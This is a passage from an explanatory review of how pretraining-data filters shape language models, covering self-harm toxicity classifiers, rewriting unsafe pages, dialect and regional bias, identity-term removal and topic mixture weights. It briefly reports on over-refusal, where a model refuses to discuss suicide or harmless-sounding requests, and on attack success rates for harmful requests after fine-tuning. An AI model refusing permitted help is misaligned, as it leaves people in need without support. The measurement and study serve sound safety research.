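| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

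Nearly 3 percent of FineWeb pages involve self-harm in this broad sense, and the toxic share is higher than in unfiltered Common Crawl. That share can rise without FineWeb adding such pages, because its cleaning rules removed a lot of other material. The researchers ran NVIDIA's domain classifier and found fewer shopping pages and more health, law and news in both filtered corpora. In C4, the toxic self-harm share is less than half that of Common Crawl. The blocklist has almost no words for self-harm, so it can't directly explain much of this difference, but C4's other rules might.

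The percentages include TTP's mistakes. If TTP were as accurate on FineWeb as in the small test, the true share of toxic self-harm pages would be about 1.1 percent (1.6 × 0.59 / 0.83).

Under the same assumption, a developer who used TTP to remove every FineWeb page labelled as toxic self-harm would lose 1.6 percent of the corpus, including about 0.7 percent removed wrongly. If all the wrongly removed pages were really topical, the filter would remove about a third of the corpus's neutral or helpful pages on self-harm. This rough estimate rests on only 17 flagged pages, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

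### Rewriting pages instead of deleting them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote unsafe pages to keep some of their information. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from 0 to 5, giving each page the highest score that applied to any part of it.

| Score | Examples from the scoring prompt | What happened to the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Kept |
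| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of stressful topics | Rewritten |
| 2 | Mild legal or medical advice without endorsement or a disclaimer | Rewritten |
| 3 | Brief mentions of self-harm or crimes, without details | Rewritten |
| 4 | Detailed references to illegal activities, encouraging self-harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Instructions for harm, publishing personal details without consent | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

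This scale mostly measures whether a page suits a general audience. A forum post on how to recover a deposit could score 2, and the charity's page on suicide prevention would probably score 3. The judgment describes a crime in detail, so it could score 4, the same as a page that encourages self-harm. The woman's account could score 3 or 4, depending on how much she describes.

To score the full corpus, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier trained on the GPT-4o-mini labels, and took the higher of the two scores. Together, the two models caught 95 percent of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, while Profanity-check caught 3 percent. The researchers accepted extra false alarms to keep unsafe text out of the safest group. One of the other language models they tried as scorers gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because of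 a supposed "suggestion of self-harm".

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Each rewrite used a random format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child, and addressed middle-school students. The model was prompted to keep all the main ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The rewritten corpus has about 100 billion tokens.

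In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, is rewritten as a child's conversation with a parent. The printed excerpt explains that lynchings were racist and wrong but leaves out the city and the year. Maini and colleagues say that rewrites from their early prompts often lost important details, and that those from later prompts kept more. A rewritten court judgment could still lose the statute, the evidence and the reasoning. A rewritten account of abuse would no longer be in the writer's own words, even if it kept every fact.

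For pages that scored 4 or 5, the model wrote a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. It then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson. If the rape judgment scored 4 or 5, the finished model might learn about the case only as something not to discuss.

The researchers also tested marking unsafe text instead of replacing it. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe passages, adding up to 5 percent of the passage's length. When the trained model writes an answer, a program can avoid continuations that are likely to lead to the marker.

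Maini and colleagues also propose a "report card" that counts harmful phrases in a corpus. Its 50 phrases for suicide and self-harm include "suicide hotline", and its other lists include "defamation lawsuit" and "medical record". The report card doesn't remove any text, but by its count, a page with a suicide hotline number makes a corpus look more dangerous.

### What the trained models did

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They then gave every model the same conversation training, which included examples of refusals, and afterward nearly all harmful requests failed. Finally, they trained the models briefly on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with, after this last step.

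| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning markers | about 8% |

Deleting every page that scored 1 or more made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The 5-point difference between the two small models could be partly chance, but the result doesn't suggest that deletion helped. The rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10 points compared with deletion alone, and the refusals and moral lessons lowered it by almost 14 more.

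The improvements don't show that rewriting preserved knowledge of law or mental health. Average scores on nine general tests barely changed, ranging from 42.7 to 43.5 percent. One of the nine, MMLU, covers both subjects, but all the models scored between 27 and 29 percent on it, when guessing would give 25. Those scores are too close to chance to show whether a filter removed something important.

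### The evidence for screening and for keeping the text

Developers have good reasons to worry about harmful text. Mendu and colleagues gave six open models the openings of passages from the web and used TTP to label what the models wrote next. When a self-harm passage began in a safe or topical way, the continuation was toxic about 15 percent of the time, the highest rate of the five categories. The researchers ended the openings at points where they expected toxic continuations to be most likely, so ordinary use would probably produce lower rates. They also didn't train any models on filtered data, so the test doesn't establish that filtering would have prevented the toxic continuations.

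Ngo and colleagues wrote short racist or nationalist statements and used a language model to calculate how likely each one was to follow the opening of a web page. If a statement was a likely continuation, they removed the page. Models with 355 million parameters trained on the remaining text produced less toxic output than models trained on unfiltered or blocklist-filtered text. This is direct evidence for screening, but they measured toxicity with Perspective and their filter didn't target self-harm, so it is stronger evidence about hateful language than about dangerous advice to a suicidal person.

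The filter was also imprecise. When 11 employees checked pages it had marked for removal, they judged that 9.4 percent were harmful and 5.9 percent explained or opposed harmful views. Most of the rest were harmless pages on other subjects.

One reason to keep the text is that models can perform worse without it. In another experiment by Ngo and colleagues, with models of 128 million parameters, a blocklist lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 49.0 to 46.2 percent. Removing test passages that contained listed words didn't eliminate the difference, so the problem wasn't limited to those words. Adding the likelihood filter didn't make it worse. Larger models trained with both filters did better on language tests than those trained with the blocklist alone, but worse than those trained on all the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier also cite an experiment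 in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity.

Together, these results suggest that it is better to remove text that promotes harm than to remove every page that mentions it. They don't support keeping everything unchanged, since Maini and colleagues got their best results by adding context and warnings. But a person in crisis needs more from a model than a low attack success rate, which a model can achieve by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

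Maini and colleagues partly checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. They report in their results that safety pretraining didn't make the model less helpful, but they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction. None of the reported tests separately examined whether the model could comfort someone who had been abused or summarise a rape judgment accurately.

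## Dialects, regional English and mentions of minority groups

A filter can remove text because of its dialect as well as its subject. Researchers have looked most closely at African American Language (AAL), which has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit, and speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Testimony or a post about depression may contain such forms, and a filter trained on edited prose could treat them as signs of poor text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAL appears in 12 open corpora and how 16 filters score it.

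### AAL in open corpora

To find AAL, the researchers used a detector that others had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. Its builders used census figures on race and ethnicity to identify which words are typical of each group. The detector gives each document a probability for each of four labels: African American, Hispanic, white and other. The researchers counted a document as AAL if African American was the most likely label, which can happen at a probability just above 25 percent.

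| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which has the largest share of African American Language (AAL), is a lightly filtered collection that developers are supposed to filter themselves. Its figure comes from a sample and has a margin of error of ±0.09 percentage points, but the paper's own document counts for that sample give 0.39 percent, so the exact share is doubtful. The first RedPajama has surprisingly little AAL, but the researchers could examine only the parts without copyright restrictions.

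The share of African American Language (AAL) is about thirty times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from. About 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens passed the educational filter, so the filter would have kept very roughly 0.3 percent of the AAL text (9 × 0.0009 / 0.03). Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because educational text wouldn't be expected to include everyday conversation, but developers also train general-purpose models on it.

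### What the detector found

These figures depend on a detector that is often wrong. Three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labelled. They found AAL features in 44.7 percent of the texts with an AAL probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23.0 percent of those with a probability of 90 percent or more. Many of the texts wrongly labelled as AAL were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The detector also mislabelled Hawaiian Creole as AAL.

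Weighting each range by its number of documents gives a precision of about 42 percent. That figure covers only the roughly 60,000 C4 documents with an AAL probability of at least 50 percent, about a fifth of those labelled AAL. The detector must also miss some AAL, especially in documents mostly in mainstream English, so the true shares could be higher or lower than the published ones.

The annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts that did contain AAL features were probably not by native speakers. Most of those texts looked machine-made, and others were companies' social-media posts or forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. If these rates hold generally, only about a fifth of the documents labelled AAL are AAL written by a native speaker. At least 12 percent of the labelled documents in C4 share a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 may therefore learn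 more about how rappers and advertisers write than about how an AAL speaker would describe an eviction or a panic attack.

### How sixteen filters score AAL

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, including a language detector, a toxicity classifier, a Wikipedia perplexity filter, the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, and language models prompted to rate quality. They compared the RedPajama-v2 documents with an AAL probability of at least 80 percent with an equal number that the dialect detector had labelled white with the same confidence. Thirteen filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, which is odd because Wikipedia bears little resemblance to AAL.

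The result is weaker evidence about dialect than it first appears. The researchers compared average scores without setting thresholds, so the result doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove. The AAL documents were about a third shorter, and some filters favour long pages. The 80 percent cut-off also selects documents in a range where annotators had found AAL features in only 23 to 31 percent of C4 texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the comparison may partly have been between lists of song titles and ordinary prose.

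A second experiment used text from known sources: transcribed conversations from the CORAAL collection, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. This is mildly encouraging for court testimony, which is also transcribed speech. But the experiment had no conversations in mainstream English for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters penalise AAL grammar. Scoring the same testimony in AAL and mainstream English would be a better test.

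Deas and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of text may matter more than the filters, because transcripts like those in CORAAL are rare online. Court transcripts could supply some AAL, but they depend on how accurately court reporters transcribe it, which is the subject of a study they cite. They urge developers of medical and legal models to keep representative AAL in their data, though they did not test any filter on medical or legal text specifically.

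### The C4 blocklist and dialect

Actual removal rates are available for one filter, C4's blocklist of banned words. Dodge and colleagues ran the same dialect detector on C4 with and without the blocklist.

| Most likely label | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White | 6.2% |

After this step, 97.8 percent of the remaining documents had the white label, 0.09 percent the Hispanic label and 0.07 percent the African American label. The counts in *Data Caricatures* imply a similar removal rate for AAL, 37 percent (from 447,032 documents to 280,604). This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since both studies used the same detector.

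Part of the gap must come from lyrics, which often contain words on the blocklist. Deas and colleagues also used a separate program to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL, and all 17 were less common in the filtered version. The omission of "is", the most common feature before filtering, became much rarer. A blocklist checks only for words, so documents with this feature probably contained a banned word more often.

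A post in which a tenant writes "he ain't fix the heat" would not be filtered out, since none of those words is on the list. Dodge and colleagues didn't break down removal rates by both dialect and subject, so the 42 percent figure can't be applied to AAL speakers' posts about their health or their landlords.

### School newspapers and the first person

Even within mainstream English, quality filters may favour some communities over others. School newspapers offer a way to test this, because they cover similar events everywhere. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools. They matched 968 schools to census and education data and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant.

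| Difference between schools | Change in average score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a county that is 80 percent rural, where 20 percent of adults nearby have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000. Another is in a fully urban county, where 60 percent of adults nearby have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. The model predicts a gap of about 10 points between their scores. Under GPT-3's partly random cut, a page that scores 0.4 is about 1.7 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.3. But these factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation in scores between schools, so a school's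 location predicts its score poorly.

An article's content mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added about 9 points. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than others of the same length and topic.

That last result matters for patients and witnesses, who mostly write and speak in the first person. A drop in score from 0.4 to 0.35 would reduce a page's chance of being kept by about a quarter. Other features of the page can easily outweigh this effect. In AboutMe, the same kind of classifier gave higher scores to individuals' pages than to organisations', and a long account of living with bipolar disorder could outscore a short, impersonal leaflet. Neither study tested patients' writing separately.

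Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's scores matched other measures of quality. It rated articles from unreliable news outlets as highly as those from reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended mostly on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. Essays about travelling in groups, which tended to describe personal experiences, ranked seventh of the eight questions.

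Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and even scored lower than fan fiction. Court transcripts might score low for the same reason as plays, since both are laid out with speakers' names and short turns. This is a guess because the researchers didn't score any transcripts.

### English from India, Nigeria and Singapore

Courts in India, Nigeria and Singapore publish judgments in English, but an English-language filter may give lower scores to pages from outside the main English-speaking countries. Lucy and colleagues linked websites to countries using the places named on "about" pages, then simulated a filter that removed the 5.2 percent of pages that a detector called CLD2 scored lowest for English. The filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

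Subject matter explains some of the difference. A cluster about industrial products and equipment scored poorly everywhere, and it contained 29.2 percent of the Eastern Asian sites. But when the researchers controlled for topic, page length and type of owner, Asia still scored lowest of any continent on all four language detectors they tested. African sites did better than Asian ones after the same adjustments, so Nigerian pages may be less at risk than Indian or Singaporean ones.

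The language detectors mistook the names of people, products and places for another language, and wrongly gave lower scores to pages that mixed English with other languages. Both mistakes could affect an Indian court judgment that names many parties and villages and quotes a witness in Hindi. All the pages in AboutMe had already passed one language detector, so the study leaves out the English pages that detector wrongly rejected.

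The Gopher rules removed pages more evenly across regions. They removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia, 30 percent from Southern Asia (which includes India), 29 percent from South-eastern Asia (which includes Singapore) and 26 percent from Northern Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa is not among the five highest or the five lowest regions, so its figure lies between 27 and 29 percent.

National income doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Lucy and colleagues found weak links between a country's gross domestic product and its average score on three filters, but none was statistically significant without China, which has a large economy and loses many pages. Scores also overlapped considerably among countries where English is the main language, countries where it is only an official language, and the rest.

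The study doesn't give separate removal rates for India, Nigeria or Singapore. The regional figures come from ordinary websites, many run by businesses. Neither this study nor the others on dialect and region tested filters on judgments, statutes or contracts from the three countries.

The supply of pages also varies greatly by country. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 random pages from C4 and found that 51.3 percent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many. Server location exaggerates the imbalance, because a Nigerian law firm can rent a server in Virginia. Based on the locations that website owners gave in AboutMe, India had about 11 percent as many sites as the United States, and Nigeria about 1 percent.

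Spelling and vocabulary differ as well. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) point out in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* that Indian and Nigerian law inherited British conventions. They compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora, and American forms were more common in all six. For spelling, the American share was 73 percent in Wikipedia, 75 percent in C4 and 77 percent in RefinedWeb.

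These counts describe finished corpora, so they don't show how much of the balance comes from filters and how much from the web. Filters could plausibly add to any imbalance, since the DCLM classifier scores pages by their words and was trained partly on instructions and answers. In 21 public datasets used to train models in conversation and safety, Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 76 percent of the variants. All ten language models they tested also found the British version of a matched text harder to predict, which could matter for perplexity filters. Nobody seems to have checked whether a court judgment spelled with "labour" scores lower than the same judgment spelled with "labor".

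Suitable text for such a test exists. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes models further trained on 19.9 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, including 1.3 to 1.6 million each from India, Singapore and Nigeria. The paper's "retention" rates of 41.5 percent for India and 100 percent for Nigeria reflect formatting, transcript quality and missing material, not a quality filter's preference for Nigerian English.

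### Identity terms and names

Filters can also reduce how often a corpus mentions a group, whoever is writing. For 22 sets of identity terms, Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly each was associated with removal by the C4 blocklist. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, works out as

association = log (removal rate for documents with the term / removal rate for all documents)

Terms for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated with removal from C4, much more so than terms for race and ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents and judged that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The wrongly removed text included legislative debates on same-sex marriage and medical material. The sample is too small for precise rates,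 but a model trained on C4 has probably been trained on less family law and health advice about gay people than the web could have provided.

The text left after filtering can also describe groups differently. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model showed a similar bias, though Dodge and colleagues don't claim that the text caused it. The choice of websites may therefore affect how a model describes a group even when the number of mentions stays the same.

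Developers rarely report such checks. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and training data and sorted the methods for reducing harm into eight types. They list ten models whose reports mention no such method for the pretraining data, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Dolma's developers, however, tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects.

Their test of seven filters on sentences that name people also compared men and women from Western and "post-colonial" backgrounds. The post-colonial group includes people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

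| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma hate filter | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
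| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Both word lists removed more mentions of Western women than of Western men, but the difference was large only for the Shutterstock list. The two similarity-based quality filters removed more mentions of Western men than of Western women. Post-colonial background made less difference than gender in most rows, and the direction of its effect varied.

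Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women. They give less weight to the losses among men because quality filters don't reliably target harmful text. But removals affect the balance of the final corpus regardless of the reason for them. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering. At the removal rates in the table, the Shutterstock list would lower that share to 21.2 percent, while the filter based on Reddit-linked pages would raise it to 24.7 percent.

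Removing some of these mentions takes little away from a model's knowledge of law or health. For example, the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. Other matches look accidental, since the phrases that most often triggered the HateBase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", which could easily appear in a civil-rights case or a divorce judgment.

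## How mixture weights and added collections change the balance

A developer who has labelled pages by topic can set the mixture weights directly instead of accepting the mixture that a quality filter produces. Training a full-sized model on every candidate mixture would take far too much compute, so developers either set the weights by hand or train many small models and extrapolate from their results.

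### Finding weights by regression

*RegMix* (2024) describes an extrapolation method that later projects adapted. The developer trains small models on random mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the mixture, searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and trains the large model on that mixture. Wettig and colleagues used this method to find weights for their 24 topics and, separately, their 24 formats.

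They generated 512 random mixtures of the topics, centred loosely on the proportions in their corpus. One mixture might have 20 percent Health and 1 percent Crime & Law, and another the reverse (invented figures). They then trained a separate 50-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of each mixture. The 512 runs took about 360 hours in total on high-end graphics chips, roughly twice as much as one full experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

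Models this small mostly guess on multiple-choice exams, so their accuracy says little about the mixture. Wettig and colleagues instead measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct answer after seeing five solved examples:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

If a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1 in 256, the loss is 8 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. If a model trained on a different mixture gives the same answer a probability of 1 in 64, the loss falls to 1.5 bits per byte, though both models might still pick the wrong option.

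The regression, a set of decision trees, predicts this loss from the 24 topic shares. To check it, the researchers left 50 mixtures out of the fitting and compared their predicted and actual rankings. The correlation was 0.89 for one target test and 0.94 for the other. They then searched in 15 rounds, trying half a million random mixtures in each and starting every round near the best mixture so far. A small penalty discouraged mixtures whose topic shares differed greatly from the corpus's.

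They also capped every topic at 6.5 times its share of the corpus. They chose this limit because they planned to select 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, so a topic whose share grew to more than about 6.7 times its original size (200 / 30) would run out of pages. Under this cap, Crime & Law could have risen from 3.1 percent to about 20 percent.

### How the target test decides the weights

The method needs a test to optimize for. Wettig and colleagues used MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene or set of instructions. They searched for the best mixture for each test alone and for the average of the two. The table shows the resulting shares of training tokens, in percent.

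| Category | Corpus | Aimed at MMLU | Aimed at HellaSwag | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
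| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 19.7 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The first seven rows are topics and the rest are formats. Aiming at MMLU instead of HellaSwag gives a model nearly three times as much text on both law and health, and almost nothing about family, friends and relationships. Neither mixture is better in general. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the topic weights aimed at MMLU scored 2 points higher on MMLU than one trained on random pages (32.3 versus 30.3), but almost 5 points lower on HellaSwag (52.7 versus 57.5). The weights aimed at HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score to 60.1 and left the MMLU score about the same.

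These weights affect patients' writing quite differently from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which kept few personal blogs. The mixture aimed at MMLU slightly increases the share of blogs. Wettig and colleagues combined topics with formats by multiplying the two weights. Health blogs would therefore make up 3.7 percent of the training text (14.0 percent of 26.4 percent), compared with about 1.5 percent of the corpus if topic and format are independent. Blogs about social life would fall from about 1.1 percent to 0.03 percent. The widower's post about antidepressants would become more likely to reach the model, but his post about the first Christmas without his wife would almost certainly be left out. The mixture also removes nearly all of Audio Transcript, the format that includes court hearings.

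The near-total loss of Social Life did not clearly hurt a model's grasp of social situations. On Social IQa, a model trained on random pages scored 49.9, one trained with the MMLU topic weights scored 48.8, and one trained with the HellaSwag weights, which was trained on the most Social Life text of the three, scored 47.6. This weakens the suggestion that FineWeb-Edu's low score on the same test came from removing such pages, though differences this small may be noise.

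### Whether exam content explains the weights

MMLU contains many questions on law and medicine, which could explain why the method raised the weights of both topics. Counting the test set questions in each field gives a rough check of this explanation. The grouping into fields is approximate, and the table's last column repeats the weight of the closest web topic.

| Field | Subjects (of 57) | Questions (of 14,042) | Share of subjects | Share of questions | Weight of closest topic |
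|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1,763 | 5% | 13% | 5.7% |
| Medicine and health | 8 | 1,640 | 14% | 12% | 14.0% |
| Psychology | 2 | 1,157 | 4% | 8% | none |
| Business and economics | 8 | 1,571 | 14% | 11% | 3.3% |

Law consists of professional law (1,534 questions), jurisprudence and international law. Medicine and health covers anatomy, clinical knowledge, college and professional medicine, genetics, virology, nutrition and ageing. The two psychology subjects are high-school and professional psychology.

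The mixture weights for law and health are very close to each field's share of the subjects. That would make sense if every subject counted equally towards the target, though Wettig and colleagues don't specify how they averaged the subjects. If every question counted equally instead, law would look heavily underweighted.

Business and economics doesn't fit the pattern, because it has as many subjects as medicine and health, yet the method cut Finance & Business to less than half its share of the corpus. A topic's weight must therefore also depend on whether its web pages help a model predict exam answers. Pages about health often explain how the body works, while many pages about business are advertising or company announcements, which contain little economics. A collection of legal text without the crime reporting in Crime & Law might have received a larger weight.

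Psychology is the hardest field to trace because it has no topic label of its own. The exam's 1,157 psychology questions could have contributed to the increase in Health, but they did not prevent the decrease in Social Life. A model can apparently learn the name of a therapy or a stage of child development without reading about people's relationships.

The counts are inconclusive because Wettig and colleagues kept the test questions out of the search to avoid tuning to the test. They describe the target as MMLU's training set, and the large training file that comes with MMLU consists mostly of questions from other exams. If they used that file, the match with the 57 subjects is partly a coincidence.

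### A separate quality cut for each domain

Topic weights and quality scores can be used together. Wettig and colleagues used the mixture to decide how many tokens each combination of topic and format should supply, then took the highest-scoring pages within each combination. A legal page was therefore compared only with other legal pages in the same format, rather than held to one cut-off for the whole corpus.

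The weights aimed at both tests change how much law and health text the filter keeps. They give Crime & Law 3.8 percent of 30 billion tokens, which is 1.1 billion of the 6.2 billion available. The filter therefore keeps about 18 percent of the Crime & Law text, compared with 11 percent under FineWeb-Edu's single cut-off. The share kept rises from 4 to 16 percent for Social Life. It falls from 33 to 16 percent for Health, because the weights give Health only half as much text as the classifier would have chosen.

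| Training set | MMLU | HellaSwag | Social IQa | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 30.3 | 57.5 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Topic and format weights, random pages | 32.7 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu, one cut-off | 34.3 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, separate cuts | 34.2 | 62.5 | 49.4 | 56.2 |
| DCLM, one cut-off | 33.4 | 59.0 | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| DCLM, separate cuts | 33.8 | 63.1 | 49.8 | 56.1 |

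Separate cuts raised the average by 2 points for FineWeb-Edu and 1 point for DCLM. Part of that gain comes from HellaSwag, which the weights were designed to improve. On the seven tests not used to choose the weights, the average gain was 1.6 points for FineWeb-Edu and 0.7 for DCLM. Both models also predicted ordinary web pages better than with a single cut-off, but still worse than a model trained on random pages.

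Choosing the mixture weights and then picking pages at random did slightly better on average than the FineWeb-Edu filter, at least for small models and tests like these.

Halving the Health text left the MMLU score almost unchanged. The discarded pages may have added little, or gains elsewhere may have offset losses in medicine. Wettig and colleagues don't report scores by subject, so we can't tell which. Filtering each domain separately also doesn't change how the classifier ranks pages within a domain. If DCLM ranks an explanation of bail above a bail statute, it will still do so when both are compared only with other legal pages.

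### Topic labels in Llama 3 and Olmo 3

In 2024, Meta used a classifier to sort web pages for Llama 3 by the kind of knowledge they contained, so that it could reduce categories over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Meta reported a final mixture of roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. Law and health presumably fall under general knowledge, but Meta's report gives no figure for either.

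The *Olmo 3* team documented its method much more fully. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices behind that method on the same 24 topics. Models with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably (a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models), while models with 15 million or more reached about 0.9. For 24 topics, 75 runs were enough, or 3 × (number of topics + 1), far fewer than the 512 that Wettig and colleagues used.

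Their regression has a simple form. For each test i, with topic shares p₁ to p_m,

predicted loss = c_i + exp(A_i1 × p₁ + … + A_im × p_m)

The numbers A measure how strongly each topic affects the test. A strongly negative value for Health on a medical exam would mean that adding health text makes the answers easier to predict. The program then finds the shares that minimise the average loss over 52 tests of mathematics, code and question answering, with a penalty for moving far from the original proportions.

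Because the program minimises an average, a subject with several tests has more influence than a subject with one. *Olmo 3* reports results on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA, but lists no separate legal exam, so law counts only as part of the humanities questions in MMLU. When the team emphasised different groups of tests, the resulting mixtures improved the skills it had emphasised.

A shortage of text doesn't seem to be what holds law back. Chen and colleagues limit how often training can repeat a topic:

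largest share = k × tokens available / tokens needed

The web data contains about 170 billion tokens of Crime & Law and 393 billion of Health. With k, the number of repetitions allowed, set to 4 and a budget of 6 trillion tokens, law could take up to 11 percent of the mixture and health up to 26 percent. The limit matters more for software development, whose share kept growing as k increased. Under a strict limit, literature received some of its tokens only because the more useful topics had run out.

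For the final model, the *Olmo 3* team chose the topic weights on an existing web corpus that the DCLM classifier had filtered, and applied them to its own pages. The weights sharply increased the share of science, mathematics and software. In trials with 1-billion-parameter models, the new mixture lowered the average loss by 0.056 bits per byte. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035.

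The team then set a separate quality curve for each topic, which determines how many times a page appears in the training data, from zero for the lowest-scoring pages to seven for the highest. In the paper's example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture calls for 80 billion. The top 5 percent would supply 35 billion of those 80 billion, or 44 percent of the topic's training data.

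This could matter a great deal for law because the team sorted pages by topic but not by format. Court judgments are therefore ranked against crime news and against legal explainers, which the classifier's reference corpus favours. A clear explanation of bail might appear seven times while many judgments don't appear at all, but nobody has published a count of the legal pages at each quality level.

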